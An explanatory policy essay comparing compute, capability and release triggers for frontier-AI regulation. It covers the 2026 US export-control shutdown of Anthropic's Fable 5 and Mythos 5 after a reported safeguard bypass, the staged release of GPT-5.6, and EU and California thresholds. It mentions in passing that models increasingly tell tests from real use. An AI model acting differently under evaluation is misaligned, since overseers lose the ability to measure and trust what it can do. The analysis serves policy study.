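# Release-triggered and capability-triggered government responses to frontier AI

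## What can set off a government response

Governments can respond to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their day, when a company launches a particular model, or they can set a capability threshold in advance and respond when any model crosses it. In June 2026 the United States did something of each kind within ten days. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a class of "covered frontier models" and has the National Security Agency (NSA) set the threshold for that class using a classified test of cyber capability. On 12 June the government directed the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two named products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access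 to Fable 5* (2026).

A trigger is the event or measurement that starts a duty or a government action. A release trigger is the launch of a particular model, or a company's plan to launch it. A compute threshold is a set amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A capability threshold is a set level of measured ability, usually in a dangerous field such as cyberattack or biological weapons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and subjects whoever exceeds it to more scrutiny. The quantity could also be a developer's headcount or a model's number of users, but AI law has so far relied mostly on compute.

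### The four parts of a rule

Calling a whole rule "release-triggered" or "capability-triggered" can mislead, because a rule has at least four parts: which models it covers, what triggers it, who decides whether the trigger has been met, and what happens next.

The June order is capability-triggered in its coverage and release-triggered in its timing. The director of the NSA determines whether a model's capabilities bring it under the order. A developer who joins the voluntary scheme gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and the government and the developer choose those partners together. The order expressly rules out reading it as a licensing requirement.

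The directive of 12 June looks different in every respect. It named two models and took effect with a letter from the Commerce Department, which made the finding itself. Any foreign access then required a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Anthropic, unable to screen out foreigners at short notice, switched both models off for everyone. Even here, "release-triggered" is a little imprecise. The launch gave the government a product to act on, but the government seems to have acted when it did because of a report that someone had found a way around the product's safeguards.

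The EU's AI Act ties some duties to training compute and others to placing a model on the market. The Act presumes that a model whose training compute meets a set threshold belongs to the most heavily regulated class. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of when the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer makes the first estimate, although the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. Some other duties, such as publishing a summary of the training content, apply to models that a company places on the market.

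The parts of a trigger are worth considering separately because each can fail on its own. A rule can identify exactly the right models but start its clock too late to be useful. It can also leave the finding to someone who has a reason not to make it. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and a great many concluded that it did not.

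### Where triggers can fire in a model's life

| Stage | What happens | What can fire |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns general skills by predicting text from a very large dataset | Compute threshold, often before the run begins |
| Reinforcement learning | The developer has the model attempt tasks and rewards good results | Compute threshold, if the rule counts this stage; capability threshold, once there is a version to test |
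| Internal use | Employees, or other AI systems, put the model to work inside the company | Capability threshold; a release trigger only if the law treats internal use as deployment |
| Limited release | Selected partners get access | Capability threshold; release trigger, if access for partners counts as release |
| General release | The public or paying customers get access | Release trigger; later, thresholds that count users |
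| Later updates | The developer trains the model further or extends it | Any of the three, depending on how the rule treats a changed model |

Compute gives the earliest warning because developers can estimate it before training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes how that estimate improves over time. Three to twelve months before training, a company planning its data centres has only a rough idea of the model's size. Two to six weeks before training, small scaling experiments give it a much better estimate. In the last days or weeks, it commits the chips and settles the configuration. Erben and colleagues favour notification at that point, since the estimate is good and the company has not yet used most of the compute. By the end of the run, usually two to six months later, the figure is certain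 but prevention is no longer possible. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) likewise expects developers to estimate compute before the large pretraining run starts.

A trigger that applies this early applies before there is a model to test. A developer who wants to argue at this stage that its model will be harmless can offer little beyond forecasts and comparisons with older models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls the underlying problem "determination time". Developers can know compute before training, test results only after development, and effects on society only after deployment. A duty cannot sensibly take effect before its trigger can be met, so a rule about the choice of training data works badly if the developer does not learn that it is covered until the public is using the model.

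The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting the model use more computing power while it produces an answer. This complicates measuring training compute, because conventions differ on whether to count compute used for reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. Estimates typically cover only the final pretraining run, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, whereas the EU Act counts all the compute used to improve the model before deployment.

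Release triggers miss internal use most easily. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal use as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, where it is already doing real work. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let them change experimental code or start training runs. Internal use doesn't generate the user reports and press coverage that follow a public launch, so outsiders depend on the company to disclose it. Kwon and Casper found that California's and New York's acts mention internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined, while a federal bill from September 2025 provided for enforcement only after external release. They trace the gap to product regulation, which assumes that risk begins when goods reach the market. That assumption fits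 AI poorly because a company can use an unreleased model to build its next one. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, report that developers increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

The distinction between limited and general release matters because a rule triggered by a public launch misses any earlier period in which a few dozen firms already have the model. The June order avoids this gap by counting back from the first release to partners.

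After launch, whether a model crosses a compute threshold depends largely on what counts as the same model. The European Commission treats all further development by the same company as part of one model's life, which begins with the large pretraining run. On that reading, an update adds to the existing model's compute total instead of creating a new model, so the total can cross the threshold after release. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing compute-threshold regime attaches duties only to training, not to inference, the running of a finished model. An operator can therefore improve a model by letting it work longer on each problem without crossing any compute threshold.

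### How to estimate training compute

A language model consists largely of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most current models a rule of thumb gives the training compute C, in floating-point operations (FLOP):

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, adding four more.

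Pretraining a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens). This is above the 10^25 threshold in the EU AI Act but below the 10^26 threshold that President Biden's 2023 executive order used.

The example uses the number of active parameters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. If this model had a trillion parameters in total, using that number in the formula would give 1.2 × 10^26, which is five times too high and would wrongly put the model above the higher threshold.

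Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reach. An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at close to 10^15 operations per second in a common number format, and training usually achieves between 20% and 60% of the peak. At 40%, training the model in the example would take 10,000 such chips about 70 days. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulation, partly because it reveals less about a model's design. The two methods usually agree, and at worst differ by about a factor of two.

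Erben and colleagues tested the short formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with unusually full public documentation. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The formula's omissions are a bigger worry than this gap. The 2.4 × 10^25 above covers only pretraining. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer must also count later training and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples. If it generated 100 samples and kept the best 10, all 100 count.

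### Capability evaluations, and why compute stands in for them

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. To test cyber capability, evaluators might give a model some flawed software and the tools a human security tester would have, then record which flaws it finds and whether it can write working attacks on them. A capability threshold uses a level of performance on such tests as a legal or practical cutoff. It measures dangerous abilities much more directly than a count of training operations does, but it requires a finished or nearly finished model, skilled evaluators and agreement on what the test should be. A poor score may also mean only that the evaluators failed to elicit the ability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. Compute can serve as a proxy for capability because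 the two have tended to rise together. A model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, and practical skills improve too, though less predictably. Compute is also easy to count and possible to estimate in advance, and cloud providers can help check it. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold exempts most universities and small firms.

A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model, because better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, and it can catch a large model that is harmless. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that a system trained on specialised data may be dangerous in one field and mediocre at everything else, so general capability scores would miss it as well.

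Regulators could skip the proxies and limit risk directly, as they do in aviation. Under US rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, regard such limits as ideal in theory but judge present estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on. They would use compute as a first filter, to find models that deserve a closer look, and capability as the main trigger for extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes much the same view in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. This approach is sensible, provided that the models the filter picks out are actually tested. Without that testing, compute alone would determine which models need safeguards, and almost no one who defends compute thresholds thinks they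 are adequate for that.

### Four tests for a trigger

Any of these triggers can look sound on paper. Four kinds of trouble show how well one holds up in use.

If a model suddenly gains a dangerous skill, either between two evaluations or from a modest amount of extra training, a capability-based trigger may set off a response only after people have begun to use the skill, or not at all.

Marketing can distract governments from what a model can do. Companies choose which results to advertise and how widely, so a government that responds to publicity may act on the most promoted model and overlook an equally capable one that was promoted less.

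A company can give a modest revision a whole new version number, or a large advance only a decimal increment. A duty that begins with each "new model" therefore needs a definition of "new" that does not depend on the name the company chooses.

Companies also compete over release dates, and a duty that must be met at launch can put a company days or weeks behind its rivals. This gives it a reason to rush the tests, call a launch a preview, or keep its best model in-house and continue using it there.

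## Government reactions to particular launches

Governments that react to a launch tend to follow the same steps. A company releases or announces a product and makes some claim about it, perhaps that it is unusually capable or has unusually strong safeguards. Then something brings the product to officials' attention, such as a data leak or a phone call from an investor. Because no legislature has written a law for the purpose, the officials look for an existing legal power that might fit and use it to restrict the product. Weeks later, after talks with the company, they lift the restriction.

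### ChatGPT in Italy and the DeepSeek app

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and for four months Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took no action against it. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users other people's chat titles and payment details. Ten days later the Garante used its powers under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. Besides the leak, it objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy. In April the Garante published conditions, including a clear notice about data use and an age check, and OpenAI restored access in Italy on 28 April.

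The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week its app led the US download chart. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what personal data the app collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and on 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Taiwan and Australia barred the app from government devices within days, and South Korea's privacy regulator halted new downloads from mid-February until late April. All these measures concerned the app and the data it sent to China, and anyone could still download the R1 model and run it on their own machines.

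In both cases the regulators were enforcing privacy and security rules, and the models' capabilities played little part. Capabilities became a larger factor in the spring of 2026.

### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as too good at hacking software for general release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a limited release called Project Glasswing, which began with 12 American technology and financial firms. The firms were meant to find and fix the flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic then added about 40 more US software companies in consultation with US security agencies.

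Foreign governments and companies wanted access too, and Washington began to treat the model as a national security matter. By early May the White House's cyber office was drafting a testing framework, and the Commerce Department had signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The executive order followed on 2 June. The Brennan Center (2026) interprets it as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with a recognition that it had to get involved.

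Meanwhile a dispute was developing over who could use the model. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 further organisations, many overseas, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite, these included a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. According to the same reports, the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic launched its next model.

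### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Several sources in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* say officials had told Anthropic that the release would be the first test case for the new executive order. Anthropic says the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute were among those who tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch.

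Within two days, researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a partner in Glasswing, reported a weakness in those safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy raised it in passing on a call about something else, and that officials sent him on to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. But a person familiar with the discussions told Cai and Haslett (*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, 2026) that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading lab's models, not just Anthropic's.

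Senior officials met the next morning. They checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and concluded they had "proof", as a White House official put it to Cai and Haslett. Three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not change their minds. The Commerce Department's letter reached the company at 5:21 that afternoon, and by 10 p.m. both models were offline. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, the letter set no end date and threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic gave foreigners access without a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction in the letter.

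The government and Anthropic give different accounts of that Friday. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, and a source familiar with the calls told FOX Business that the company had dismissed the government's first warnings. Another official, quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

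These accounts conflict less than they seem to. They all agree that officials wanted the model taken down that day and that Amodei spent the calls arguing that the finding did not justify doing so. The officials took this as a refusal, while Anthropic saw it as a discussion of the evidence, which it had not yet seen in writing.

The more important disagreement is about how serious the weakness was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that it made the equivalent of a cyber weapon usable, and officials told FOX Business that it gave access to the full abilities of the restricted model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tried to reproduce Amazon's results on other models. Many weaker models matched most of the results, and every model tested did as well as Fable 5 on the most serious one, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese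 model Kimi K2.7. Dozens of security practitioners also thought the reported findings showed no unique hacking ability, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic, but of the two sides, only Anthropic has published any, and it has a commercial interest in the model. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests.

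### How access came back

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by that weekend. At first it was unclear what would satisfy the government. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first report of the order, cites an official as saying that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, which Anthropic could not do for it. Within days the talks had shifted to Anthropic's safeguards. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the company arrived believing it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, told Anthropic that its changes were not good enough. Anthropic made more changes, and the agency heads signed off one by one.

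The first relief came on 26 June and applied to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

According to Anthropic's own post, the government lifted the controls on 30 June and users got the models back on 1 July. The controls therefore lasted 18 days and the public outage 19. Axios also gives 1 July for the return of public access, but *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) gives 30 June. When public access returned, Anthropic was still negotiating over Mythos 5 for many of its Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

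Anthropic made a modest fix by training a better classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the new classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

### Is access to a hosted model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public notice or comment. The department has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United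 States.

The provisions that Lutnick cited are an odd fit for the letter. One concerns exports for military intelligence use in a short list of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, and the other allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter nonetheless covered all foreigners and did not say what military intelligence use the models served.

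More fundamentally, Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. Under the rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable user types a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or source code. According to Harvard Law Review, calling that a release is a considerable stretch. The department itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

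The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of doing this. If users can extract a model's abilities that way, giving them access might amount to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review counters that deemed exports do not include object code, the form of a program that machines run, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

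Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes a more favorable view of the government's authority and finds it at least plausible. He argues that it depends on what the government was controlling. Model weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only the company's foreign employees, and Anthropic might need some of those employees to repair the safeguards. The model's answers might also qualify, because the rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include cyberattack tools. General access to the running model is the hardest to fit under export law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think existing law went that far.

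Even if some answers count as exports, a ban on all foreign use makes sense only if Anthropic's safeguards fail to block the dangerous ones. The government has published nothing on whether the safeguards fail.

No court resolved either. Legion LegalTech, which had built its business on Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. It dropped the suit once access returned, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Court review is generally weak against short emergency orders because they can do their damage and expire before a judge rules.

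Four House members, two from each party, had meanwhile sent Lutnick twelve questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether the department had tested those models against the same standard, and who would decide when access could return. An established rule would have settled most of these questions in advance.

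### GPT-5.6 and the early-access lists

While both Anthropic models were still offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source said the offices made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

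The request was capability-triggered in a loose sense, since officials were reacting to what OpenAI had shown them the model could do. But another developer couldn't use "Mythos-like" as a threshold to test its own model against, because the phrase compares one company's product with a rival's and nobody has published how close the resemblance must be.

OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of approved organisations at around 20. The administration approved customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, and the eligibility criteria were unclear. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and everyone else. OpenAI also reports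 that the model did not reach "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its own safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI nonetheless acknowledged that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for a phased release.

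CAISI then tested the model, with OpenAI's engineers on hand in Washington. On 7 July a source said that the administration had given the green light, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official objected to the wording, telling Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) on the model's clearance that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies.

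This seems legally correct. The executive order rules out mandatory licensing, and nobody has identified a legal instrument that bound OpenAI. But the request came 13 days after the same administration shut down a competitor's best products in an evening, and a company in OpenAI's position would have been rash to treat it as optional. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement that grew out of the order voluntary in name only.

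In July the government moved from limiting one launch to choosing the early users of future ones. Until then Anthropic had picked the members of Glasswing in consultation with officials, and OpenAI had picked those of its equivalent, Daybreak. That month the administration set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which it and private companies would find and fix software flaws. People familiar with the plans told CNBC that the White House would use Gold Eagle to decide which companies could have new models early, and that future rollouts would need explicit approval for each partner, according to a report reprinted as ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The White House again replied that everything was voluntary. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that in August the White House agreed on a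 framework with the leading companies but kept the thresholds and the list of trusted partners private, so a software firm that wants to protect itself with the newest model can't find out how to qualify.

### The cases compared

| | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | DeepSeek app in Italy, 2025 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 | GPT-5.6, US, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What set it off | A data leak | Sudden popularity, then the company's answers about data | Amazon's report of a weakness in safeguards | A planned launch of a model with "Mythos-like" capability |
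| Evidence available | The leak and OpenAI's data practices | DeepSeek's own replies | Amazon's findings and an NSA check, both unpublished | Previews and CAISI tests, unpublished |
| Legal basis | GDPR | GDPR | Export control law, in dispute | None; a request |
| Time to act | Four months from launch, ten days from the leak | Ten days from R1's release | Three days from launch, one day from Jassy's call | Before launch |
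| Remedy | Stop processing Italians' data | Stop processing Italians' data | Licence for any foreign access | Preview for about 20 approved organisations |
| Outcome | Service back after four weeks, on published conditions | The model itself stayed free to download | Controls lifted after 18 days, public access back a day later | General release after 13 days |

### Speed and evidence

Governments can react very fast. The US government went from a phone call to a worldwide shutdown in a little over a day, a speed that would be hard to match under any procedure with notice periods and appeals.

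A government responding to a particular launch can also consider evidence that a fixed threshold would miss. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so they have the same raw abilities and fall on the same side of any compute threshold. They differ in their safeguards and in who has access. A government would want to act on a finding that safeguards had failed on a product with hundreds of millions of users, and no measurement taken during training could have produced that finding. In June, though, officials made little use of this advantage, since the first order treated both identically.

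The speed of the government's response is also less impressive if measured from April, when Anthropic announced that it had a model with dangerous hacking skills. The government issued an executive order about eight weeks later and imposed no binding restriction until 12 June, by which time well over a hundred organisations were on the approved list for the model. Officials acted within a day only once they had a complaint about a public product. The delay is partly defensible because Anthropic's limited release was itself a precaution and gave them time, which a less careful company might not have done.

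### Standards and remedies

The lack of a published standard did the most harm. Anthropic could not have complied in advance, and other developers learned little from its experience about how to avoid the same treatment. Anthropic argued that applying the June standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases, since every known safeguard can be bypassed by some technique in some circumstances. Italy handled ChatGPT better in this respect. The Garante also acted abruptly, but within two weeks it had published what OpenAI had to do and by when.

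Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for such weaknesses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a scale that would score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June finding would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. Companies that draft such a scale have an interest in where the threshold is set, so a government would need to set its own. The scale would still give companies and governments specific criteria to debate.

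The remedy was blunt because export controls sort people by nationality, which had little to do with whether Fable 5's safeguards worked. The ban cut off foreign firms that were using Mythos 5 to repair their software, and it formally barred Anthropic's own foreign researchers from the models they were supposed to fix. Rasser attributes this to the lack of a standard process for judging security concerns and the lack of proportionate remedies, which leads officials to fall back on emergency controls and private pressure. A better classifier ended the dispute, and officials might have demanded one first if they had had a power suited to that demand.

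### Who complains, and about whom

The June action also depended heavily on who brought the complaint. Jassy runs one of the world's largest companies, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and he was already due to speak to the White House that day. An independent researcher with the same findings would probably have written to Anthropic and waited. The order named only one lab, although Jassy's concern extended to every leading lab.

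Many people suspected retaliation. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge later found the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic unlawful, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports. Rozenshtein notes that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls and that the government reportedly had no plans to impose them on comparable models.

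Some evidence counts against this suspicion. Two weeks later the administration also held back GPT-5.6, although OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration than Anthropic was. Bessent, who took Amazon's complaint forward, had earlier helped to repair relations with Anthropic. Concern about cyberattacks could explain most of what officials did. But the suspicion is hard to dispel because nobody outside the government can check the decision against a rule.

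The administration's allies disagreed about the direction of its policy. Sacks had defended the June order, but by the end of that month he was warning, in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), that restricting access to the best American models put the country's AI strategy at risk. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and Sacks called it "concerning". Washington can pull an American product within hours, but it has no similar power over a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

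Other officials came to see export controls as lasting leverage over AI companies. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that they were an appropriate way to keep those companies in line. Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that he cited the June case as proof that the government would act, saying that Anthropic was under controls within two hours of refusing to pull its model. By his account, the refusal triggered the controls, so a more cooperative developer with an equally capable model would have been less likely to face them.

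## Compute thresholds in law

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had no published standard to check its model against. Several governments have tried to avoid that problem by setting a numerical threshold in law, most often an amount of training compute. The threshold usually determines which models and developers a law covers, but it less often determines when developers must act, because the largest duties tend to apply when a company releases a model. Most duties begin either before a training run ends or at the model's release. Very few begin when the run ends, which is when *Beyond Training* says compute-based regimes impose them.

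### Where 10^26 came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 is no longer in force, but most later laws use its threshold of 10^26 training operations. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the cut-off as 10^20 operations per second together with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at its theoretical peak, or in about a month at 40% of that.

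The order required a company to report once it was developing such a model or intended to, regardless of release. Its reports covered training plans, the protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari argues that the order still showed that governments can administer compute reporting. This seems generous given that the scheme lasted less than 15 months and never had a permanent rule. Ansari also concedes that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to mislead.

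### The EU AI Act

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities" and so belongs to the class of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission can fall before training ends, if the developer already knows that the model will cross the threshold. The developer can argue with its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class.

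The Commission can exempt models above the threshold and designate models below it, including ones that a panel of independent scientific experts flags. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a large effect on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

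Developers in the class must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act gives few dates for this work. The Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show compliance, fills in most of them:

- Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, a developer settles its safety framework, a general plan for handling systemic risk.
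- During development, it runs lighter evaluations at points it has chosen in advance, which it can define by training compute.
- By the time it places the model on the market, it gives the Commission's AI Office a model report with its risk analysis, test results, safeguards and reasons for considering the risk acceptable. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report.

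Reaching the compute threshold triggers the notice and the framework, while release sets the deadline for the model report, which would give a regulator the most information about a particular model. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

A company that keeps a model in-house may never reach the deadline for the model report. According to *Beyond Training*, the legal scholar Matteo Pistillo has established that the Act covers internally deployed AI systems with only narrow exceptions, but nobody has worked out in much detail how its duties would apply to them.

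The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to fine developers since 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Ansari's main objection is that the threshold is fixed while training compute grows. By his figures, the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it would grow from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold but gives no formula for doing so. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The argument for keeping it low is that the Commission can exempt a harmless model it knows about but may not hear of a dangerous one just below the threshold. Each unnecessary notification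 still takes up the developer's and the AI Office's time.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with the intention of using that much compute. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

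The revenue test exempts small firms, but it can also exempt a rich laboratory without revenue. Performing 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at 40% of peak speed. Renting the chips at an assumed two dollars an hour would cost about $140 million, which a well-funded start-up could pay out of investors' money before earning anything.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of an old one, before or when it deploys the model. For smaller developers, the report contains little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute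 to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

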